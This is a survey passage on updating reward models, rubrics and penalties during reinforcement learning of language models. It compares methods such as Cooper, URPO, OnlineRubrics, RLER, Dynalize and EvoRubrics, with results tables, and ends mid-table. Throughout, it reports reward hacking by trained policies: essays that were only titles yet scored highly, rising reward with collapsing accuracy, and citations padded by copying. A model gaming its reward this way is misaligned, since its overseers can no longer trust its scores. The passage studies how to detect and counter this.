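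Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A better reward model can only reinforce good responses that the policy still produces. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement and worked better with the larger reward models, but it couldn't recover the most badly overoptimised runs.

The most reliable version of the loop therefore discards the policy after every round. The final policy starts from the original model and trains for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward model. The earlier policies mainly produce the kinds of responses that the next reward model must learn to judge. This supports retraining a reward model between runs, but it is weaker evidence for changing one during a run.

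### Why the loop may not settle

Wolf and colleagues also ask whether repeated retraining must eventually produce a reward model that needs no further retraining. They call a reward model "performatively stable" if training a policy against it, collecting new comparisons and retraining would reproduce it. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

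Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. If two very different responses score 0.80 and 0.81, a policy that fully maximises the reward will always write the second. Lowering the second score by 0.02 makes the policy switch completely to the first. A strong KL penalty would make the switch more gradual, but the one in these experiments was very weak.

A similar problem occurred within each round. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide differences between the two scores for the highest-scoring responses. The distributions first became more alike as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. They diverged again as the policy moved further away, even in the last round.

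### Updating the reward model at every step

A shorter round gives the policy less time to exploit a new reward model. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, shortened it to a single training step for mathematics problems. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and a reward model called VerifyRM scores them after reading the problem and the reference answer. GRPO then updates the policy. In the same step, the reward model learns from a pair of responses to each problem:

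- **The correct response** is one of the 16, chosen at random from those that a rule-based program called Math-Verify accepts.
- **The incorrect response** is a rewritten version of the correct one. A language model changes it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if the program still accepts it.

Hong and colleagues chose this procedure because the program's acceptances are reliable enough to use as positive examples, but its rejections would make poor negative ones. In their test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right, or 96%. But it also rejected 204 right answers, often because of their format, and these made up 28% of its rejections.

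The rewriting probably also helps because the two responses share much of their wording. A bonus for style adds about the same amount to both scores, so the reward model can't use style to tell them apart and has to learn from the error instead.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because two of the averages printed for the Qwen model don't match those scores.

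| Training reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify, fixed | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's test accuracy began to collapse around step 120, while its average training reward rose to nearly 1.0, the maximum. The reward model was giving wrong answers almost the maximum reward, so its scores no longer tracked correctness and barely distinguished one answer from another. When the reward model was updated during training, the average reward stayed around 0.5.

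A standard accuracy test would not have predicted that only one of the two versions would remain reliable when a policy trained against it. On VerifyBench, a fixed set of answers, VerifyRM scored 89.4% before reinforcement learning and stayed around 89.7% throughout the updates.

These results are strong evidence against freezing this reward model, but much weaker evidence against fixed evaluators in general. This is because the Math-Verify program never changed, and training with it alone came within about half a percentage point of Cooper on both models. Cooper also needs Math-Verify and reference answers to correct its reward model, so it can't be used unchanged for counselling or fiction.

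Other methods use different signals to correct the reward model. According to Zong and colleagues, RL Tango (2025) trains its verifier on whether final answers are correct, while CoVerRL (2026) uses the majority answer when there is no answer key. This makes the method more widely usable, but a majority vote can't expose a mistake that most of the responses share.

### One model as policy and judge

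Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, dispense with a separate reward model. A single language model learns to answer prompts and to judge answers, using three kinds of training data:

| Data | The model's task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Solve the problem | A program |
| Ranked responses from existing datasets | Score the responses | Agreement with the known ranking |
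| Open-ended instructions | Write a response | The model's own scores |

For the ranking task, the reward is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses form six pairs, so getting five right and one wrong earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight responses, reads them together and scores them, and GRPO uses those scores as rewards. Lu and colleagues leave these instructions out of the first 100 steps so that the model can learn to judge before its scores are used as rewards.

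Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on mathematics. Training the same model against a frozen reward model, which also reads several responses and writes out scores, gave 42.2 and 32.7. With Qwen3-8B, URPO again did better on AlpacaEval (39.3 to 36.8), but its mathematics average was slightly lower (39.6 to 39.8).

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge. Both methods used a program to score the mathematics problems, so an outdated reward model can't directly explain the difference there. The URPO policy was also trained on ranking tasks, while the other policy wasn't, and that extra training may account for some of the improvement.

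The judge in URPO also gets no new outside information about the current policy. Its weights change at every step, but the ranked responses come from five existing datasets. If the policy develops a behavior that is absent from those datasets, they don't show how people would react to it.

URPO still needs the ranked data. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges responses, the frozen reward model scored 83.6. A model trained on all the URPO data except the rankings scored only 62.4, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. Lu and colleagues report that URPO produces a better judge than the frozen reward model, with a score of 85.2. But that score comes from a run without open-ended instructions, in which the model never rewarded its own responses. A run with open-ended instructions but no mathematics or code scored 84.7.

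### A reward model as the policy's opponent

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* avoids new human comparisons by treating training as a game. Its developers first collect a "golden" answer to each prompt. The reward model learns to score the golden answers above the policy's responses, and the policy then learns to raise its own score. The two sides take turns, pulling the following quantity in opposite directions:

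average score of the policy's responses − average score of the golden answers

Training pushes the policy to maximize this difference and the reward model to minimize it. A second training term keeps the reward model consistent with an existing set of human preferences, and a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point.

In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the golden answers and the policies had 7 billion parameters. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences was 67.1% after one round and 67.6% after three, compared with 63.0% for an ordinary reward model. The best policy trained with the adversarial reward model beat its starting model on 74.2% of prompts, compared with 68.9% for the same method with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. The ordinary reward model had never seen GPT-4's answers,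 so some of the gain probably comes from that extra information and could be achieved without adversarial training.

Without the human preferences, the reward model's accuracy fell to 56.6%, too low to be useful for training. Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart the policy, and here it was also safer to train a new reward model each round than to keep updating the same one. Continual updating produced the best policy in the second round, but the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy less and less, and training failed in the third.

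### Why an adversarial reward model can stop discriminating

The game comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, while a discriminator learns to tell them from the originals. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, and a particular image has probability density p among the real ones and q among the imitations. Its best estimate of the probability that the image is real is

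D = p / (p + q)

If p is three times q, the estimate is 0.75. As the generator improves, q approaches p. At the ideal equilibrium the two are equal everywhere, so the discriminator can keep training but has no difference left to learn, and its best output is 0.5 for every image.

The same would happen in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* if the policy learned to write exactly like the source of the golden answers. Every possible reward model would then give the policy's answers and the golden answers the same average score.

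The loss function used in practice would go further and push the scores together. Take two responses whose scores differ by d. If the policy and the source of the golden answers are equally likely to write each of them, either response is as likely as the other to be labelled golden. The average loss is then

−½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

This is 0.69 when d is 0 and 1.13 when d is 2, so the reward model does best on these pairs by giving both responses the same score. Only the human preferences would still train it to score them differently.

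Even a reward model that is retrained therefore won't always be able to tell better responses from worse ones. Losing that ability would do no harm if the golden answers were the best possible, because the policy would have nothing left to learn. But a policy can surpass them. The reward model would still learn to score each golden answer above the policy's response, even when the response was better, and would push the policy back towards the golden answers.

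New human comparisons don't have this limit. People can compare two of the policy's own responses, so the reward model can keep learning as long as they can tell which response is better.

### Updating evaluators in practice

Some developers already update evaluators during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described one approach in its 2025 announcement of the model Kimi K2. K2 acts as its own "critic" on tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a research report, and uses rubrics to compare pairs of its responses. The critic keeps training on the current policy's attempts at tasks that a program can check, which is meant to keep its judgements accurate as the policy changes.

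In reinforcement learning, "critic" can also mean a network that predicts how much reward the current policy will earn from a given point in a response, which is how *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* uses the word. This kind of critic has to change with the policy even when the reward model stays fixed, so a report that a laboratory "updates the critic" does not always mean that the laboratory is changing its standards of quality.

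Moonshot's approach assumes that learning to recognise correct solutions also improves judgement of open-ended work, but the announcement does not compare the updated critic with a frozen one. In URPO, a model trained on preferences, mathematics and code judged responses slightly better than the reward model trained on preferences alone, which suggests that some of this skill carries over. But a model trained without preference data scored low, which suggests that checkable tasks can't replace preferences. Moonshot also trained K2 on preference data before reinforcement learning, to make it a competent judge.

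A product with many users can keep supplying new feedback. *LLM-Auction* (2025) proposes using this for advertising in chatbot responses. In each round, the developer deploys a frozen policy, collects users' reactions, updates the reward model on them, and then trains the policy against the fixed reward model. The policy learns only from pairs of responses whose scores differ by more than a set threshold, which leaves out the close comparisons that reward models often get wrong. The feedback always concerns recent responses, but it measures how users react to advertising, which may differ from what is good for them.

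For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek replaced the retrained reward model of *DeepSeekMath* with fixed programs that compute the reward in *DeepSeek-R1* a year later.

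## How are rubrics and penalties rewritten during training?

Written criteria can also change while the policy trains, without retraining the evaluator. In several methods, another language model with frozen weights reads some of the policy's recent responses and revises the criteria. The methods differ in when this model edits, what it reads, what it may change and how they filter out bad edits.

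### New criteria from pairs of responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that starts with rubrics written by people and adds criteria at every training step. In one example, responses to a question about how to test for carbon dioxide earn 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses earn these points, but one adds the useful detail that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. An editor that compares the two responses can detect this difference, which the rubric doesn't capture.

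For each prompt, the method follows these steps:

1. It pairs eight of the current policy's responses with eight from a comparison policy, which is either the model before reinforcement learning or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair and the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. Its instructions tell it to look for signs of reward hacking and to base every criterion on something in one of the responses.
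3. A second pass merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. A judge scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so a criterion lasts only if the editor finds it again.

The method filters new criteria only by merging duplicates. It doesn't check whether they separate the responses or agree with expert judgement. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the editor added a criterion against switching languages partway through, which none of the human-written criteria covered. It also required a concise answer with only the necessary steps, and then required an economic analysis, an alternative route and advice on scaling up.

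Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They prove that the error in a policy update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. If a rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, adding the one with weight 3 lowers this limit by 60%. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is correct and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover cases where an editor adds a bad one.

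They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from separate runs on expert-written science and mathematics problems.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
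| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics (previous policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain over human-written rubrics alone is 8.6 points, on AlpacaEval. The judge in that test tends to prefer longer answers. On the length-controlled version, which corrects for this, the same policy gains only 2.4 points, so much of the improvement probably comes from length. The human-written rubrics alone raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the length-controlled win rate.

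Criteria based on comparing two responses outperformed criteria based on single responses, and Rezaei and colleagues credit the comparison. But in the single-response version, the editor was given only the starting model's responses and none from the current policy, which could also explain the difference.

### Keeping the criteria with the most spread

OnlineRubrics has no rule for dropping criteria that don't help. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, added one to their method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER). They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. For most questions, GPT-4.1 first reads search results and writes a set of initial criteria, which stay in place throughout training. Each step then works as follows:

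1. The policy writes a group of responses. GPT-4.1 reads them all, along with the searches behind them and the existing criteria.
2. It writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a newly discovered fact, and negative ones penalise a flaw, such as copying search results word for word to make the citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
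4. The method deletes any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same. It ranks the others by standard deviation and keeps a fixed number from the top of the list for the next time the question comes up.

Suppose the policy has written four responses about whether a drug works, and the method has room for two of these four added criteria:

| Criterion | Best response | Second | Third | Worst | Standard deviation | Outcome |
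|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a summary table | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Reports the largest trial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Explains why the trials disagree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | Dropped |
| Cites at least one source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Deleted |

Deleting the last criterion loses nothing for this group. But the top-ranked criterion rewards the two worse responses, and the method drops the criterion that does most to rank the responses correctly. If the two remaining criteria have equal weight, the worst response ties with the best, and the second-best comes last.

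Ranking by standard deviation also favours all-or-nothing criteria over graded ones, because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when half are 0 and half are 1.

Sound initial criteria can limit the damage, but *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which the initial criteria were unsound. It ran RLER as a baseline for deciding whether a clip is humorous, with a 9-billion-parameter model writing the criteria. For one clip that was not humorous, three initial criteria assumed that it was, while two added criteria rewarded the answer that it was not. The pruning rule may keep such contradictory criteria because it checks only the spread of their scores.

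RLER can catch flaws that nobody anticipated. When Shao and colleagues trained a policy on a single task, writing a survey paper, some responses contained Python code. The editor wrote a negative criterion about irrelevant code, and such responses became less common.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Shao and colleagues also trained with the initial criteria alone to measure what the added criteria contributed. Without the added criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. These runs were shorter than the main one, but they suggest that the added criteria account for a fairly small part of the improvement.

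The quality of the initial criteria also mattered. In another comparison, fixed criteria based on search results led to an average of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria that a language model wrote from memory.

The editor didn't have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

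### Revising a shared judging prompt

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, revise one judging prompt for a whole task instead of separate criteria for each question. In their main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to write essays, and their method, Meta Policy Optimization, revised the prompt after every ten batches. The editor reads a random sample of recent essays with their scores and the current judging prompt. It then works in three stages:

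1. It checks whether the scores were deserved and looks for loopholes that the policy may be exploiting.
2. For each sampled essay, it proposes a revised rubric, which may have new criteria, examples or wider scoring ranges.
3. It merges the proposals into one prompt, which the judge uses until the next revision.

The method doesn't test the new prompt before using it.

GPT-4o compared pairs of essays from the trained policies, and Kim and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They ran the comparisons separately for each judge size, so the ratings are comparable only within a column.

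| Judging prompt | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 794 | 889 |
| Simple prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert-written prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Prompt that GPT-4o refined before training, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Simple prompt, revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

With the larger judge, the revised prompt leads the best fixed one by 133 points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons.

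The expert-written prompt was the best fixed prompt with the smaller judge but failed completely with the larger one. The policy learned to write only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity", which often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, although they used the same random seed. Policies trained with the revised prompts also wrote only titles or wrote in Chinese at times, but later revisions corrected this.

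People can also revise a prompt between training runs. Two of the same researchers had helped refine an essay prompt by hand over more than 60 runs, in response to the reward hacking they saw in each. Meta Policy Optimization started from a simple prompt and needed only one run, yet its policies rated higher than those trained with the hand-refined prompt, by 145 points with the smaller judge and 61 with the larger one.

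The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 50.4%, compared with 49.3% for the best fixed prompt. On summaries of legislation, the method's policy produced wording closest to that of human-written summaries, but GPT-4o judged summaries better when they came from the policy trained with the prompt GPT-4o had refined. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's judgments may have been biased towards its own standards.

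Most of the meaningful changes to the essay prompt came in the first five to ten of the 40 revisions, so the policy may have benefited mainly from a better prompt rather than from continued revision.

### Does the rubric have to keep changing?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMARIS* by reusing the final criteria from an adaptive run as a fixed rubric. After each step of an adaptive run, a language model diagnoses problems in the responses, using reference answers where they exist, and summarises what it finds. The rubric editor, GPT-5.1, reads the latest summaries and searches a memory of the whole run for similar problems and earlier edits. It can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria, or leave them unchanged.

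Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, with one set of criteria for all the prompts in each area. The table shows the mean of their seven benchmark scores:

| Criteria during training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Initial criteria, fixed | 53.1 |
| Changing, with no memory | 53.2 |
| Final criteria from an adaptive run, fixed from the start | 54.5 |
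| Changing, with memory | 54.8 |

Using the final criteria, unchanged, from the start of training produced about 86% of the full method's gain. The remaining difference of about 0.2 points could easily be noise, since repeated evaluations of a single trained model often varied by more than that. Most of the benefit therefore came from better criteria, and changing them as the policy learned added little.

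A developer still has to run the adaptive training once to obtain the final criteria. Similarly, in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with retrained reward models, the early policies were useful mainly for improving the next evaluator. Editors without a memory did hardly better here than the initial criteria, which weakens the case for using them.

The method takes a lot of compute. Its analysis uses about 2.7 million tokens per training step. Waiting for each edit to finish nearly doubled the training time, to about 146 hours. When the editor ran in the background, training took about 80 hours and the results were almost the same, although the judge sometimes used criteria one version out of date.

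### Subtracting penalties from a reward model's score

Baldo and colleagues keep a frozen reward model as the measure of quality and change only a list of penalties. In their method, Dynalize, the reward for a response is

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties it triggers

Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties of 0.5 each, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. Their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so training favours the second reply. Under the standard formula for reward models, a 0.5-point lead corresponds to a 62% predicted preference for the higher-scoring reply. A single penalty reverses the order of two replies only if the predicted preference for the penalised one was below 62%.

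The list changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 responses, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their scores and whether each was above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses, because the reward model already discourages the lower-scoring ones. A flaw must appear in at least two groups, and a judge must be able to recognise it in a single response.
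3. A second pass rejects any proposal that an active penalty already covers. The method adds at most one new penalty each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every response against the active penalties. The method retires a penalty when none of the responses in a step trigger it.

The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't wait for them. Over 200 steps, the method found 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories, covering habits such as asking several questions at once, lecturing patients about psychology, and raising the stakes of a story to a cosmic scale.

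| Benchmark | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The policies trained with penalties ended with lower reward-model scores but higher benchmark scores. Even the best checkpoint from the run without penalties did not match their benchmark scores. Most of the MindEval gain came from more natural and less formulaic language, the area that training on the reward model alone had harmed most.

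GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the results, so the policy might have learned behavior that GLM 5.2 in particular scores highly. But at step 200, two other AI judges gave Dynalize larger leads (0.52 and 0.70 points) than GLM 5.2 did (0.43).

The published penalties also show weaknesses in the filters. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of psychology or of how a technique works. If several were active at once, a reply containing one short explanation would lose 0.5 points for each. In the story task, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45, which suggests that overlong stories returned after the method had retired the penalty. Unlike AMARIS, Dynalize does not store past penalties.

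### Retraining the reward model on the discovered flaws

A developer could use Dynalize's list of flaws and examples to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses generated during training. The preferred response in each pair triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter. The other answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

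Its accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a new policy trained against it without penalties, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues also ran Dynalize with the new reward model and report that it found mostly different flaws. One was extremely short closing replies, such as "Night." or "Talk soon.", which may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties concerned wordiness. Some old flaws remained, such as asking several questions at once and repeating the patient's words before asking a question.

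One round of corrections was not enough in this experiment, but retraining at every step, as Hong and colleagues did for mathematics, might still work. The new pairs also contained no fresh human judgements. The old reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so the pairs could pass on any of its biases that the penalties had missed.

### Rewarding qualities or penalising flaws

The methods differ in what they add and in how long an addition lasts:

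| Method | When the editor acts | What it changes | When an addition disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | Adds positively weighted criteria | At the end of the step |
| RLER | Every step | Adds rewards and penalties | When its scores vary too little |
| Meta Policy Optimization | Every ten batches (essays) | Rewrites a shared prompt | When the editor removes it |
| AMARIS | Every step (shared criteria) | Edits any criterion or weight | When the editor removes it |
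| Dynalize | Every five steps | Adds at most one penalty | When no response triggers it |

New positive criteria can teach a policy something that the original evaluator did not score. In the carbon dioxide example, a penalty could discourage the irrelevant remark, but only a positive criterion would reward the useful one. The risk is that each new criterion rewards adding more content. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics made up mostly of such criteria led to longer and less accurate answers.

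Adding positive criteria also dilutes the existing ones. OnlineRubrics divides the score by the total positive weight, so if all criteria have equal weights, adding eight to a rubric of ten cuts the original criteria's share of that weight from 100% to 56%. *RARE* avoids this by replacing saturated criteria one for one and giving each replacement the same maximum score.

Penalties are more limited because the policy can avoid every listed flaw and still write a mediocre response. Dynalize therefore depends on its reward model to score good responses above mediocre ones.

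### Acting before or after a habit spreads

All five methods learn from responses that the policy has already written. *RubricArmor*, which repairs rubrics before training, criticises adaptive rubrics for this, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. With Dynalize, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" at first grew just as it did without penalties, and stopped growing only once a penalty explicitly covered the habit.

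A proposer that reads a small sample will usually miss a rare habit. If 1% of replies show the habit, independently of one another, it will appear in at least two of Dynalize's 16 sampled groups only about 4% of the time. At 10%, the chance rises to about 84%.

Adding a penalty too late also makes it less effective. If all 16 replies in a group have the habit, the penalty lowers every score by 0.5 and leaves the advantages unchanged. This would almost never happen if 60% of replies had the habit, but it would happen in about 85% of groups if 99% did.

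*MetaRubric* (2026) changes the rubric more slowly and cautiously, and only between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous wording without changing the core meaning. These limits help keep the standards from drifting, but they also prevent the method from adding rules against habits the rubric never mentioned.

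## What happens when the rubric writer is trained alongside the policy?

In the methods described so far, a frozen language model edits the criteria by following written instructions. Several research groups instead train the model that writes the criteria. Its reward depends partly on how well its criteria distinguish between the policy's current responses, so training favors criteria that capture new differences when the old ones disappear.

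### Scoring every answer with every rubric

In EvoRubrics (June 2026), Ding and colleagues update the policy and the rubric writer in the same training step. Both run on one underlying language model. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights amounting to about 0.5% of the model, and training changes only the adapters. For each medical question, a step works as follows:

1. The policy writes M answers. The rubric writer, which sees only the question, writes N rubrics. Each has 9 to 11 criteria, about half of which add points for a strength and half of which subtract points for a fault.
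2. A frozen judge scores every answer with every rubric, producing a matrix with M rows and N columns.
3. An answer's reward is the average of its row.
4. A rubric's reward depends partly on the standard deviation of its column.
5. GRPO updates both adapters, comparing answers with answers and rubrics with rubrics.

Ding and colleagues use four answers and four rubrics. Here is a smaller example with three answers and two rubrics:

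| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Row average | Policy's GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | +1.02 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | +0.34 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | −1.36 |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.327** | **0.082** | | |

Rubric 1 spreads the answers four times as widely as rubric 2. If the rubrics are otherwise equal, rubric 1 gets an advantage of +1 and rubric 2 gets −1, so the rubric writer becomes more likely to produce rubrics like the first.

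Rubric 1 also has more influence on the policy. Rubric 2 ranks answer A last, but the row averages follow rubric 1's order because its gaps are larger. A widely spread rubric therefore has a stronger effect on both models, and it misleads both if its order is wrong. The rubric writer's reward includes three other terms meant to prevent this, which favour varied criteria, similarity to expert rubrics and usefulness for revising answers.

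The rubric writer isn't rewarded for low scores, although Ding and colleagues call the interaction adversarial. The standard deviation of the scores is zero whether every answer fails or every answer gets full marks.

### Results in medicine and beyond

Ding and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 4,000 HealthBench questions. They first fine-tuned each model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also trained with the fixed rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench.

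| Test | 4B, before RL | 4B, fixed rubrics | 4B, EvoRubrics | 8B, before RL | 8B, fixed rubrics | 8B, EvoRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (% of points) | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| RaR-Medicine (% of points) | 45.7 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (1 to 10) | 7.50 | 6.04 | 7.74 | 7.96 | 7.25 | 7.48 |
| FollowBench (% fully correct) | 38.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

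The last two tests, MT-Bench (general conversation) and FollowBench (instruction following), are not medical. EvoRubrics beat the fixed rubrics on all four tests, although the larger model's MT-Bench score still fell. Some of the smaller model's gains only recovered what it had lost in the initial fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, it had scored 56.0 on RaR-Medicine and 47.8 on FollowBench.

Each result comes from a single run, and the training judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also graded the tests. Training the rubric writer accounts for only part of the improvement. When Ding and colleagues froze the writer, the policy still did better than with the physicians' rubrics, though worse than with the full method. The frozen writer produces four new rubrics each time, so averaging over several rubrics may help even without training the writer. The full method took 60.5 hours, and the fixed rubrics took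 33.9.

The trained rubric writer was not a good general judge. On RubricBench, a judge uses the rubrics to predict which of two responses people preferred, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training raised accuracy from 48.9% to 51.9% for the smaller model and from 50.0% to 52.4% for the larger one. Even the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 53.0%, and most of the test lies outside the writer's medical training. Still, rubrics can apparently improve a policy in one field without being good at predicting what people prefer in general.

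### Writing criteria after reading the responses

The rubric writer in EvoRubrics must predict from the question how the answers will differ. In DynamicRubric (July 2026), the writer reads the policy's eight responses before writing yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen model then checks each response against the criteria. Training rewards the writer for criteria that some of the eight responses meet and others don't, and for agreement with an existing ranking of other responses.

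*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* illustrates the effect with a question about the angular momentum of a hurricane. One response makes a sensible estimate, while the other assumes that the storm rotates far too fast. Before training, the rubric writer's criteria were whether a response showed its steps, used the right formula, stayed on topic and gave its answer in the required format. Both responses met these criteria and scored 15 points each. After training, the criteria included whether the response derived the rotation rate from wind speed and radius. The better response then scored 53 and the other 24.

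The method alternates between training the rubric writer on the policy's responses, with the policy fixed, and training the policy, with the writer fixed. It starts with the writer. The table compares policies that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, using win rates for the first two benchmarks and scores for the others.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
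|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235B model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

Nemotron identified the preferred response on JudgeBench 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the trained rubric writer. Yet training with Nemotron produced the weakest policy in the table, which fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that accuracy alone does not make a reward model useful for training.

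Unlike the fixed-rubric method, DynamicRubric uses a rubric writer that sees the responses, has learned from ranked examples and can be trained further as the policy changes. The paper's comparison of fresh and stale evaluators, described earlier, tests the effect of this further training. The improved policy gained more from a rubric writer updated on that policy's responses than from the stale one on all four benchmarks.

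The stale writer still helped, but less than the updated one. The updated writer's extra training could explain its advantage. The researchers could have checked this with the copy they trained for a second round on the initial policy's responses, but they tested it only as a judge and didn't use it to train a policy.

Tencent also tested a model trained with DynamicRubric in WeChat Search, which uses AI to answer tens of millions of requests a day. Compared with the previous production model, it produced statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, and it now handles all the traffic. The paper gives no figures, for commercial reasons. The test shows that the method works at scale, but the previous model was not a version trained with fixed rubrics, so we can't tell whether updating the rubric writer caused the increases. More searches and more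 time spent could also mean that users had to work harder to find what they wanted.

### One model in both roles

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) uses a single set of weights both to answer questions and to write criteria. It is a different method from the similarly named EvoRubrics. The model writes eight responses, reads them, and proposes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects invalid or redundant criteria, and a larger frozen model applies the rest.

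The reward for a set of criteria has three main parts: the share of criteria that pass the validity check, the share that separate the responses, and the correlation between the set's scores and those from the other sets. A memory holds up to ten added criteria per question and drops any that every response satisfies. A base rubric, written before training, stays fixed. The policy's reward combines its scores on the base rubric and on the newer criteria.

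Guan and colleagues ran each main experiment three times and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, to grade the results. Their medical experiments with an 8-billion-parameter policy help to separate the effect of training the rubric writer:

| Source of criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
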